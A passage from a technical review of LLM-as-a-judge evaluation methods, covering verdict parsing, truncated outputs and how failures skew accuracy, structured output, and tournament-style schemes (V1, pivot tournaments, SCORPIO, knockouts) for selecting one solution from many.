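3. the last number in double square brackets
4. a number labelled "score" or "rating", or written as "4 out of 5"
5. the last standalone whole number within the range of the scale

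The parser returns the first valid match. Its first four steps require some sign that the number is a score, but the fifth does not. The fifth step correctly reads "I would give this a 9", but it also gives the correct $280 solution to the bookshop problem a 2, because the output stopped just after the judge mentioned two philosophy books. The $295 solution would then win with any rating above 2. A strict parser would at least detect that a rating was missing.

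Taking the last number in the output is riskier for a judge's rating than for a math answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same 1,319 solutions to GSM8K problems. Measured accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number, 87.87% when it accepted only a number after the expected marker, and 54.59% when it searched more loosely for phrases and equals signs. A solution usually ends with its answer, and a wrongly extracted number will rarely match the answer key. A judge's reasoning, however, contains many small numbers, and any of them from 1 to 10 could be mistaken for a rating.

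Laddha and colleagues extract verdicts with a six-step parser. The last step takthe final occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text, so a judgment that breaks off after "the first subtotal is correct" would count as a verdict of correct. With this parser, 13 of their 16 small judges gave readable verdicts more than 99% of the time. The lowest rates were 94.0% for Llama-3.2-1B with a limit of 10 tokens and 95.3% for Qwen3-0.6B with a limit of 8,192. The share of outputs with a real verdict may be lower, since the parser also counts accidental matches.

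Using another model as the parser carries the same risk. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) describes three models that read verdicts from analyses of whether code has a security flaw. When an analysis contained a verdict line, the models almost always agreed with a simple parser. They still reported a verdict for more than 99% of the about 5,200 analyses that had no such line. Some of those analyses probably implied a verdict, but it is unlikely that nearly all did.

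A parser bug can also produce false verdicts without raising the rate of parsing failures. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a parser searched for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT", so it matched the "CORRECT" inside "INCORRECT". It counted 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones for a small model on trivia questions. The researchers noticed the error because they had already read wrong answers in the transcripts.

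### Outputs that reach the token limit

Verma also varied the token limit while Qwen3-8B solved the same GSM8K problems. The model was solving problems, not judging answers, but a token limit also applies to a judge that writes out its reasoning.

| Token limit | Outputs that reached it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

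With a limit of 256 tokens, 40.8% of outputs finished but 51.55% were correct, so at least one output in ten gave the right answer before reaching the limit. Because an output that reaches the limit can still be readable, a program should count cut-off outputs and unreadable outputs separately.

Raising the token limit does not always help, because a judge stuck repeating itself can fill any limit. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare chat answers at temperature 0, and about 24% of its outputs were unreadable because they reached 4,096 tokens before the verdict. Ayyagari attributes this to the model repeating the same text, probably because the experiment restricted its internal reasoning to 128 tokens.

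### Why dropping failures can mislead

Many researchers leave unreadable outputs out of the accuracy calculation. This is harmless if failures are random, but harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, which is more likely to reach the token limit. Suppose two judges each compare 50 easier and 50 harder mixed pairs. If Judge A runs out of tokens on half of the harder ones, its accuracy is calculated from 50 easier pairs and only 25 harder ones.

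| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easier pairs | 90% | 92% |
| Accuracy on harder pairs, when readable | 60% | 64% |
| Readable outputs | 75 | 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 45 + 15 = 60 | 46 + 32 = 78 |
| Accuracy with failures dropped | 80% | 78% |

Judge B is more accurate on both kinds of pair but has the lower overall score because more of its readable outputs are for harder pairs. If a higher limit let Judge A finish every comparison, with the same accuracy on each kind of pair, its correct verdicts would rise from 60 to 75, but its reported accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%.

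Real failures depend on difficulty. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a parser could not read 0.3% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 25.2% of its answers to the graduate-level questions in GPQA. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 0.0% and 3.6%. Both models were answering questions rather than acting as judges. Ayyagari's judge also failed much more often on some prompts than on others. Its overall failure rate was 24%, but most prompts kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, so the rest must have lost at least 38% of theirs on average. Ayyagari found no identifiable kind of prompt behind the failures.

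*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) justifies dropping unparseable outputs by attributing the failures to the models rather than the parser. The models contradicted themselves, buried their answers or repeated text endlessly. Since a user would run into the same problems, this is a better reason to count the failures as errors. The choice made little difference there because only 1.3% of outputs failed.

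### Other ways to handle a failure

Evaluators can count an unreadable output as wrong only in a test with known answers. The resulting score is the accuracy of a system that returns nothing when the judge's output is unreadable. A system that has to choose a solution needs another rule, and each alternative has drawbacks.

The program can record a failed comparison as a tie, but it should still store the reason, because the judge never declared one.

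A default rating such as 5 often penalizes a solution whose rating can't be read. Judges that rate solutions one at a time often give most of them a 10, and a 5 then almost eliminates the solution. The judge's median rating for the same problem would be a more neutral default.

Retrying may reproduce the same failure under greedy decoding, but hosted models vary even at temperature 0. Ayyagari ran 80 prompts in two orders, ten times each, and only one of the 160 combinations failed every time. Retrying can still introduce bias. Suppose a judge finds a flaw in half of its attempts, but those attempts are longer and 60% of them run past the length limit, while the attempts that miss the flaw always finish. Then 20% of all attempts give a readable "flawed" verdict and 50% give a readable "no flaw" verdict, so about 71% of readable verdicts miss the flaw. Retrying until an output is readable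 gives the same 71%.

Resuming a truncated output keeps the attempt, which retrying would discard. Singh and colleagues did this with the models they had trained, whose outputs had grown longer. When a model reached the limit while still reasoning, the program added a sentence saying that time was short and the response had to follow directly, closed the reasoning section and allowed 2,000 more tokens. However, a judge that has not yet reached the flaw will have to give its verdict before it finishes checking.

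When few outputs are unreadable, the rule for handling them makes little difference. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that 94.2% of 52,500 correctness judgments by seven models were readable. The choice between counting the unreadable ones as positive, counting them as negative and dropping them changed the error rate by less than 2 percentage points for five of the models, and by at most 6.1 for the other two. More than half of the unreadable outputs came from the smallest model, which produced them 23% of the time.

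### A ranking that depends on the rule

The choice matters much more when a judge fails often. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Rubric-RM, a model trained to compare two responses using a rubric, or list of criteria. GPT-4o's scores determined the correct verdict for each pair, so the test measures agreement with GPT-4o on quality. The coin-toss row is calculated from the other figures.

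| | General prompts: 4B | General prompts: 8B | Science: 4B | Science: 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable outputs | 62.7% | 39.6% | 72.7% | 40.1% |
| Accuracy, failures wrong | 32.2% | 22.8% | 48.7% | 21.0% |
| Accuracy, coin toss | 51% | 53% | 62% | 51% |
| Accuracy, failures dropped | 51.3% | 57.5% | 67.0% | 52.3% |

On the general prompts, the 4B judge wins by 9.4 points if failures count as wrong, and the 8B judge wins by 6.2 points if they are dropped. The crossover depends on the credit c that each failure earns:

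32.2 + 37.3c = 22.8 + 60.4c

This gives c ≈ 0.41. The 8B judge scores higher under any rule that counts more than 41% of failures as correct, including a coin toss. On the science questions, the 4B judge scores higher under all three rules.

The 8B judge's 57.5% covers only the 39.6% of pairs it decided, which may be easier than the 62.7% that the 4B judge decided, so it does not establish that the 8B judge has better judgment. Comparing the judges on the pairs that both decided would be fairer. A system that must always choose, and tosses a coin when the judge fails, would gain little from either one, because the results would be close to guessing. Xie and colleagues note that they adapted Rubric-RM to a setting it was not designed for, so its usual failure rate may be lower.

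### What one failure costs

An unreadable rating leaves a candidate solution without a score, whereas an unreadable comparison makes two candidates lose one match each, and both may have other matches.

| | Calls | Chance that a given candidate has no result |
|---|---|---|
| One rating each | 16 | 5% |
| Two ratings each | 32 | 0.25% |
| Two comparisons each | 16 | 0.25% |

With one rating each, the chance that at least one of the 16 candidates has no score is 56%. Two comparisons per candidate protect against this just as well as two ratings per candidate, and they use half as many calls because each call covers two candidates. The advantage shrinks if failures cluster on hard problems, or if reading two solutions takes more reasoning and so causes more truncation. In a joint rating, an output that stops after the first score can't be used as a comparison, even though that score is readable.

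### Structured output

Developers can prevent many failures by restricting the tokens that the judge may produce, a method called structured output or constrained decoding. The developer supplies a schema, and the software blocks tokens that would break it. For example, the schema might have a field for the explanation and a field for the verdict that can contain only "A", "B" or "tie".

With such a schema, Ayyagari's failure rate fell from about 24% to about zero, and in the full experiments at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. The schema put the explanation first, so the judge could still reason before deciding. This order may matter, since Biskupski and Kleber found that a prompt asking for the verdict first did slightly worse on average. Ayyagari did not measure whether the schema changed the judge's accuracy.

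Evidence on accuracy comes from other tasks. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), four small Qwen models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and restricting them to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Extracting information into a more complex format gave mixed results. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared a schema that appeared only in the prompt with one that the provider also enforced, on 115 items:

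| Model | Valid format, prompt only | Valid format, enforced | Change in accuracy of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | +3.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | +2.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | −0.7 points |

In *ExtractBench* (2026), which uses much larger schemas, enforcing them lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because providers rejected some of them. A judge's schema needs only two or three fields, so it is less likely to have these problems.

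A program can also avoid parsing by using the probabilities the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No", as Gulati and Wunder did. When Xie and colleagues tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on 1,200 science answers, the share of usable outputs rose from 95.0% to 100%, but agreement with GPT-4o's labels rose only from 52.3% to 53.8%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

### What to disclose

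Readers need to know the token limit, the share of outputs that reached it, the parser's rules, the number of retries and how failures were handled. *PRIMEAPE* reports how many outputs followed the format exactly separately from how many contained a valid verdict, so readers can see how many verdicts were recovered only by lenient parsing. A researcher should also check a sample by hand for scores the parser extracted wrongly, because the failure rate doesn't include them. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* checked 500 outputs and found that the parser extracted a wrong answer in 0.9% of cases and found no answer in 1.3%.

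Studies should report accuracy with unreadable outputs counted as wrong, accuracy with them excluded, and the share of outputs that were readable. Chen and colleagues report all three figures and list ties and invalid outputs in separate columns, so a reader can recalculate the results under another rule. Ayyagari also set a threshold in advance and stopped any run in which more than 1% of outputs were unreadable.

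Refusals should be counted separately, because a judge that declines to answer has not made a wrong judgment. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates refusals from malformed outputs and never assigns a malformed output the nearest label. When some judges refuse, it compares the judges on the items they all answered, and also reports a second figure in which each refusal counts against the judge.

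## Choosing one solution from many

A judge rates or compares a few solutions at a time, but the user wants one solution out of N. Pointwise rating takes N calls, one per solution. Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, because each solution is compared with N − 1 others and each comparison covers two solutions. This is 28 calls for 8 solutions, 120 for 16 and 8,128 for 128. Showing each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

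Most pairwise methods compare only some of the pairs. They need a way to choose which pairs to compare and a rule for turning the results into one score per solution. A judge can agree fairly well with reference scores overall and still choose badly. On chat preferences, Landesberg's pointwise judge achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect best-of-four selection would bring.

### V1: weighting wins by their margin

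V1, the method of Singh and colleagues, uses the gap between two joint ratings to decide how much a comparison counts. For ratings r_i and r_j from 1 to 10, the weight is

w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, 0.1)

The largest possible gap is 9 points, so the weight runs from 0.1 to 1. Because a one-point gap already has a weight of 0.11, the minimum of 0.1 affects only ties, which would otherwise count for nothing. The result v_ij is 1 if solution i wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. A solution's score is its weighted win rate:

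μ_i = Σ_j w_ij v_ij / Σ_j w_ij

Suppose a solution wins one comparison 9–4, ties another 7–7 and loses a third 6–7.

| Ratings | Result v | Weight w | w × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–4 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 7–7 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.767 | 0.606 |

The weighted win rate is 0.606 / 0.767, or 0.79, while the ordinary win rate is 1.5 / 3, or 0.50. The clear win counts five times as much as the narrow loss. Likewise, a single 10–1 loss cancels nine one-point wins. Weighting therefore helps only if the judge is right more often when the gap between ratings is large.

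### V1: choosing which pairs to compare

V1 starts every solution at a score of 0.5 and works in two phases. In the coverage phase, the program pairs the solutions at random, then gives each one a second opponent whose score is as close as possible to its own, so that no solution's score depends on a single comparison. With 16 solutions, this phase normally takes 16 comparisons.

The remaining comparisons follow a Swiss system, a tournament format used in chess that pairs players with similar results. The program sorts the solutions by score and works down the list, pairing each with the closest-scoring available solution in the next eight places. It updates the scores after each round. The program can compare the same two solutions again, because it considers earlier pairings only when choosing between equally close opponents.

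Singh and colleagues allow N, 2N or 3N comparisons for N solutions. With 16 solutions and a budget of N, the coverage phase uses all the comparisons and the Swiss phase never starts. A budget of 3N gives each solution six comparisons on average.

The argument for comparing closely matched solutions comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If one solution beats another with probability P, the information that one result provides about the difference in their utilities is P(1 − P). This is 0.25 for an even match but 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time. The argument is weaker when the goal is a correct solution, since two solutions may have similar scores because both are correct or both are wrong. In that case, learning which one the judge prefers doesn't help the user.

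### What V1 gained over pointwise rating

Singh and colleagues compared V1 with pointwise rating on the same candidate solutions, with each model judging its own work. The last column gives the gains as numbers of problems.

| Model and benchmark | Problems | Gain over pointwise rating | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, CodeContests | 165 | 7.3 points | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, CodeContests | 165 | 6.7 points | 11 |
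| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | 8.6 points | 24 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | 4.3 points | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT | Probably 30 | 10.0 points | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HMMT | Probably 30 | 6.7 points | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 5.0 points | 15 |

GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, rose from 66.1% to 73.3%. The largest gain in percentage points was on HMMT, but it has the least evidence behind it. The paper doesn't state the number of HMMT problems, but gains of 10.0 and 6.7 points are consistent with solving three and two more problems out of 30.

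On SWE-bench Lite, the model wrote eight patches for each software issue. The judge saw only the issue and the patches, without the rest of the code or any test results. V1 resolved 33.3% of the issues, compared with 28.3% for pointwise rating and 26.3% for always taking the first patch. Tied ratings may explain part of V1's lead over pointwise rating. In the examples from this test, the pointwise rankings contain long runs in the patches' original order, such as 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 4, 2. A program that leaves tied patches in their original order would produce such runs if many patches had the same rating.

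V1 improved accuracy most where the model was inconsistent. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6, GPT-OSS-20B was right on 40.2% of single attempts, and V1 with 3N comparisons raised this to 63.9%. On easy problems, single attempts were already right 99.3% of the time.

In these comparisons, V1 could make up to three times as many judging calls as pointwise rating. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues gave each method 64 model calls, including those used to write the solutions. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, V1 averaged 45% on the programming benchmarks, compared with about 33% for pointwise rating.

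With 64 calls each, V1 wrote 16 solutions and made 48 comparisons, while the pointwise method wrote 32 solutions and rated each one once. The extra solutions make it more likely that at least one is correct, but they also add incorrect ones that may receive a 10. A stronger pointwise baseline would have rated 16 solutions three times each and averaged the ratings. The test therefore shows that comparing solutions was a better use of the calls than writing and rating more of them, but not that it was better than repeated rating. V1's comparison calls were also longer, because each included two solutions.

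### The pivot tournament

Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by measuring every solution against a few strong ones, called pivots. Their method has three steps:

1. The program places the N solutions in a random circle and compares each one with the next. Every solution appears once as A and once as B, so a constant preference for either position cancels out on average.
2. The k solutions with the best average results become the pivots.
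3. The program compares every other solution with every pivot, and the pivots with one another. The solution with the best average over all its comparisons wins.

The circle, or ring, takes N comparisons, the matches between pivots and other solutions take k(N − k), and those among the pivots take k(k − 1)/2. The total is

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

For 20 solutions and 4 pivots, this is 20 + 64 + 6 = 90 comparisons, compared with 190 for every pair. The program doesn't repeat pairs from the ring, however. The four pivots take part in five to eight ring comparisons, depending on how many of them are neighbours, so the program makes 82 to 85 comparisons.

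Instead of counting wins, the method converts each pair of scores into a preference. It first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then calculates

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_i − R_j)))

Two rescaled scores can differ by at most 1, so the preference stays between 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27 and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, even if the judge gives one solution the top score and the other the bottom score with complete certainty. These numbers are not realistic probabilities of winning, but selection uses only their order.

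The narrow range of preferences, from 0.27 to 0.73, affects which solution wins because the curve is almost a straight line there, close to 0.5 plus a quarter of the score difference. Averaging the preferences is therefore nearly the same as averaging the score differences, so one large win can outweigh several small losses. The table applies both rules to joint ratings from 1 to 10.

| Results | V1's weighted win rate | Average preference in the pivot tournament |
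|---|---|---|
| Solution P: three wins by 1 point | 1.00 | 0.528 |
| Solution Q: one win by 7 points, two losses by 1 point | 0.78 | 0.543 |

V1 ranks P higher and the pivot tournament ranks Q higher, on the same kind of ratings.

Kwok and colleagues use an average instead of a total because pivots take part in more comparisons, but an average doesn't correct for the strength of the opponents. A pivot is compared with every other solution, including the weak ones, while a non-pivot is compared only with the pivots and at most two others.

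This can make the method reject a correct solution that wins every comparison. Suppose the judge scores one correct solution at 0.9, six plausible but incorrect ones at 0.7 and thirteen weak ones at 0.3. In the ring, the correct solution is between two plausible ones, and the other four plausible ones are each between two weak ones. Those four have the largest average margins and become the pivots. The correct solution beats all six opponents it meets by 0.2 and averages 0.550. Each pivot loses to it but beats thirteen weak solutions by 0.4 and averages 0.565, so the program selects an incorrect solution. V1's win rate would give the correct solution a perfect score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the preferences, as Zhou and colleagues do with verdicts on programs, would also put it first because the model accounts for the strength of the opponents.

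The schedule seems to have made little difference. Kwok and colleagues collected 20 attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 and tried several schedules. Their totals imply that the program compared attempts on about 70 of the tasks, so the table divides the totals by 70.

| Method | Comparisons per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, budget N | 20 | 64.6% |
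| V1, budget 3N | 60 | 65.6% |
| V1, budget 5N | 100 | 65.9% |
| Pivot tournament, k = 1 | 37 | 65.8% |
| Pivot tournament, k = 3 | 67 | 66.2% |
| Pivot tournament, k = 9 | 138 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 187 | 67.4% |

The first 20 comparisons per task produced 81% of the improvement from comparing every pair. With three pivots and similar compute, the pivot tournament beat V1 by 0.55 percentage points, about half a task out of 89.

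The method's main results also depend on the probability-weighted scores, which make ties rare. With five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench 2 task, selection raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%, which is 38% of the way to the pass@5 of 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, it raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.2%, which is 25% of the way to the pass@3 of 84.4%. The SWE-bench result is not evidence about the schedule, because a ring of three solutions already includes every pair.

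### SCORPIO: random groups of four

SCORPIO, the method of Buvanesh and colleagues, compares solutions by their average ratings instead of running a tournament. The program shuffles the N solutions, divides them into groups of four and asks the judge to rate all four solutions in each group from 1 to 10. It repeats this M times with new random groups and selects the solution with the highest average rating. With groups of K solutions, this takes MN/K calls, so one round for 128 solutions in groups of four takes 32 calls.

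Each group of four contains six pairs, so those 32 calls place 192 pairs side by side. But the judge rates each solution only once per round, and that rating may depend on the other three solutions in the group. Changing the groups between rounds reduces this dependence. If the groups stayed fixed, four solutions that share a mistake could all receive an undeserved 10 in every round.

Buvanesh and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each judging its own 128 solutions per problem, on HMMT, LiveCodeBench v6 and puzzles from Reasoning Gym. They measured cost in dollars, including writing the solutions, and limited judging to the price of three rounds of pointwise rating. Their pointwise baseline also averaged repeated ratings, which the equal-budget test of V1 did not include.

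On HMMT and the puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of V1 or pointwise rating, whichever was better. It also matched their best accuracy at 17% to 41% lower cost. On LiveCodeBench v6, all three methods reached about the same accuracy, but for GPT-OSS-20B, SCORPIO did so at 18% lower cost. Repeated pointwise ratings can therefore match the accuracy of comparisons on some programming problems, although rating alone did worse elsewhere.

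The researchers also ran the pivot tournament with GPT-OSS-20B, using one criterion to match their own prompt, whereas Kwok and colleagues normally average over three. SCORPIO's best accuracy was 8 points higher on HMMT, and on LiveCodeBench v6 it reached the same accuracy with two-thirds of the total compute. The comparison of the schedules is fair, but it may understate what the full pivot method can do.

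All these methods remained well below pass@N. Averaged over the two models and three benchmarks, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off 14.3 percentage points below pass@128. The gap tends to grow with the number of solutions. V1's gap to pass@N widened from about 5 to 11 points when GPT-OSS-20B's pool on LiveCodeBench v6 grew from 8 to 128 solutions. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but it also contains more incorrect ones that the judge may overrate. The bias–variance decomposition showed that most of SCORPIO's remaining ranking error was bias, so more rounds would do little to close the gap.

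The same ratings can also save computation when applied to unfinished solutions. In a further experiment, the program paused after every 2,048 tokens, up to four times, and had the judge estimate each solution's chance of success. Each time, it dropped the lowest-rated quarter, so at most 41 of 128 attempts continued to the end. On LiveCodeBench v6 with GPT-OSS-20B, this search was 10 points more accurate than the better of two alternatives, one using token probabilities and the other a specially trained judge. Its accuracy was again below pass@N.

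### Knockout tournaments with several judges

Guan and Du's method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, chooses a solution with a knockout tournament. Each match eliminates one solution, so a tournament among N solutions needs only N − 1 matches. Five judges vote on every match. For mathematics, they look at units, domain knowledge, edge cases, calculation errors, and overall quality and clarity. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, so one match takes ten calls and a tournament among eight solutions takes 70.

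The method had the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of three solution-writing models and five tasks. The tasks were two sets of competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and two chess tasks. The alternatives were choosing the most common answer, using a trained scoring model, and having the same aspect judges approve or reject each solution on its own. The table shows accuracy on mathematics and also includes a tournament in which five general votes per match replaced the aspects.

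| Selection method, 8 solutions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | GPT-5.2, AIME | GPT-5.2, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 96.7% | 50.5% | 66.0% | 26.9% |
| Approval votes by aspect | 96.7% | 50.5% | 78.0% | 36.6% |
| Tournament, general votes | 95.3% | 49.5% | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| Tournament, votes by aspect | 98.0% | 54.8% | 82.7% | 39.8% |

The tournament with general votes did worse than approval votes by aspect in all four columns, and in nine of the ten settings that Guan and Du tested. Comparing solutions in pairs was therefore not enough on its own to beat judging each solution separately. The full method did better than either, but its advantage over approval votes was statistically clear in only one of the four mathematics settings, GPT-5.2 on AIME, where the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 10.7 points. The advantage was clear in seven of the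 ten settings with confidence intervals.

A knockout is risky when only one solution is correct, because that solution has to win every round. With GPT-5.2's HMMT solutions, the five judges chose the correct solution in 82.9% of pairs that had one correct and one incorrect solution. At that rate, if results were independent, a single correct solution among eight would win all three of its matches 57% of the time. The risk is lower when several solutions are correct, because one can still win the knockout after another loses.

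Guan and Du conclude that a knockout tournament captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons, but in the one case they tested, more matches brought a worthwhile gain. The task was to complete a legal chess move, and GPT-5.2 generated all the solutions.

| Selection method | Matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0 | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Double elimination, where a solution must lose twice | 14–15 | 72.3% |
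| Every pair, most wins | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection (pass@8) | – | 80.0% |

The knockout achieved 56% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, and comparing every pair achieved 81%. Comparing every pair got 17 more of the 300 problems right, a difference of 5.7 percentage points, but required four times as many matches.

### What the comparisons cost

The number of calls only roughly indicates how much compute a method uses, because a call with four solutions is longer than a call with one. The table assumes 500 tokens for the problem and instructions, 2,000 tokens for each solution, and one judge and one order per comparison. "Stages" are sets of calls that must wait for earlier results.

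| Method | Calls, N = 16 | Tokens read, N = 16 | Stages, N = 16 | Calls, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating each | 16 | 40,000 | 1 | 128 |
| Three ratings each | 48 | 120,000 | 1 | 384 |
| Three rounds of random groups of four | 12 | 102,000 | 1 | 96 |
| Knockout | 15 | 67,500 | 4 | 127 |
| V1, budget 3N | 48 | 216,000 | 6 | 384 |
| Pivot tournament, k = 4 | Up to 70 | Up to 315,000 | 2 | Up to 630 |
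| Every pair | 120 | 540,000 | 1 | 8,128 |

Groups of four use a quarter of the calls that three separate ratings need, but the judge still reads almost as many tokens. Any further saving depends on whether the judge writes less when it analyses four solutions together, and writing out reasoning often costs more than reading. The dollar costs that Buvanesh and colleagues report are therefore more useful than the number of calls.

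The number of stages affects how long the user waits. All the calls for ratings or random groups can run at the same time, whereas a knockout among 128 solutions has seven rounds that must run one after another. Adding judges or judging each pair in both orders multiplies the number of calls. Guan and Du estimate that their tournament reads up to about four times as many tokens as approval votes by the same judges, and 3.5 times as many for eight long solutions.

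### Chosen opponents or random ones?

V1 and SCORPIO take opposite approaches to choosing which solutions to compare. Singh and colleagues found that pairing solutions with similar scores, as V1 does, worked better than pairing them at random. With 16 solutions by GPT-OSS-20B for each LiveCodeBench v6 problem and 48 comparisons, V1 selected a correct solution for 76.3% of the problems and random pairing for 72.5%. Buvanesh and colleagues later found that random pairs reduce variance faster and give similar or lower ranking error.

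The earlier result is weaker than it looks because the two accuracies differ by only five of the benchmark's 131 problems, with 100 correct selections for V1 and 95 for random pairing. Even if random pairing never succeeded where V1 failed, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value would be higher if each method succeeded on some problems where the other failed. Buvanesh and colleagues repeated each procedure 20 times, which gives a better estimate of how much the results vary.

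The studies also used different measures. Selection accuracy depends only on which solution comes first, while ranking error covers every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. A schedule could be better at putting a correct solution first but worse at ordering the rest. The later study used 128 solutions instead of 16, and the two methods calculate scores differently. V1 uses a win rate, which can be high because a solution faced weak opponents, and matching it with stronger ones can correct this. SCORPIO averages the ratings themselves, and beating a weak opponent doesn't automatically earn a high rating. Choosing opponents at random may therefore do less harm in SCORPIO than it did in the test of V1.

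Both findings can be true. Solutions with similar scores are harder to tell apart, so the judge's verdicts on them vary more between runs. V1 also bases later pairings on early scores, so one noisy rating can change the rest of the schedule. Both effects would make variance fall more slowly. But close matches also compare a correct solution with the incorrect ones the judge rates highest, which may expose errors that comparisons with lower-rated solutions would not.

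The bias results are consistent with this explanation but mixed. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and pairs in both methods, Buvanesh and colleagues found that V1 had lower bias on LiveCodeBench v6 and SCORPIO had lower bias on HMMT. With Qwen3.5-4B and groups of four for SCORPIO, V1 had lower bias on both benchmarks at higher budgets, but its higher variance cancelled the advantage.

Random groups are the simpler default because they need no intermediate scores and all the calls can run at once. Close matches might be useful later, after several random rounds have made the scores more stable and left a few leading solutions to choose between. Neither study tested that combination.

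## When pairwise judging helps and when it misleads

V1 and SCORPIO usually selected correct solutions more often than isolated ratings did, but other researchers have found that comparing answers makes judges worse. The most useful evidence comes from studies that tested both formats on the same answers.

### Choosing between two answers and among four

Landesberg obtained opposite results in two experiments on chat responses. In the larger one, GPT-5 rated responses one at a time from 0 to 100, then compared 7,000 pairs of them, with ties allowed. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieved.

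| | Separate ratings | Pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, decided pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties half correct | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 500 of these pairs, one response was deliberately bad. These easy pairs raise both recovery figures, but they don't explain the difference between the formats. If all 500 were judged correctly in both formats, agreement on the other 6,500 pairs would be about 57% with ratings and 79% with verdicts.

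Roughly 17 of the 20 points of agreement gained from pairwise judging come from pairs that the ratings left tied. About 60% of pairs were tied, and GPT-5's verdicts on them were 78.5% accurate, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Accuracy on the tied pairs rose from 66.3% when the responses were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart.

In the smaller experiment, the judge had to choose the best of four responses. The table shows recovery with four ratings, with all six pairwise comparisons, and with only four of the six.

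| Judge | Ratings | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

A judge that is right on 80% of pairs should normally also find the best of four responses after seeing every pair, so having four responses instead of two can't explain this reversal. The samples are small, and the results look noisy, since leaving out two comparisons improved recovery for both judges. Recovery with GPT-5's ratings was 79.8% here but 21.0% on the main set of 5,000 prompts, so the candidates or the reference scores may not be comparable between the two sets.

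In a third experiment, on 3,741 prompts, pairwise verdicts again did better than ratings, raising recovery in choosing among four responses from 20.7% to 51.3%. However, almost none of the prompts had verdicts on all six pairs, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. The evidence that verdicts helped GPT-5 choose between two chat responses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they helped or hurt with four.

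### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

Researchers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. This correlation can be high even if the judge always chooses the wrong response.

| | Reference score | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, response A | 0.9 | 85 |
| Easy prompt, response B | 0.8 | 90 |
| Hard prompt, response A | 0.3 | 25 |
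| Hard prompt, response B | 0.2 | 30 |

The correlation over all four responses is 0.97 because the judge can tell which prompt received better responses. But it prefers the worse response to each prompt, and the correlation becomes −1 if we subtract each prompt's average from its scores.

In Landesberg's main experiment, the overall correlation was 0.47 and the correlation within prompts was 0.27. Differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between responses to the same prompt, made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

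Under simple assumptions, recovery equals the correlation within prompts. Let O be a response's quality, Z independent noise, and ρ the correlation, with O and Z both following a standard normal distribution. The judge's score is then

S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

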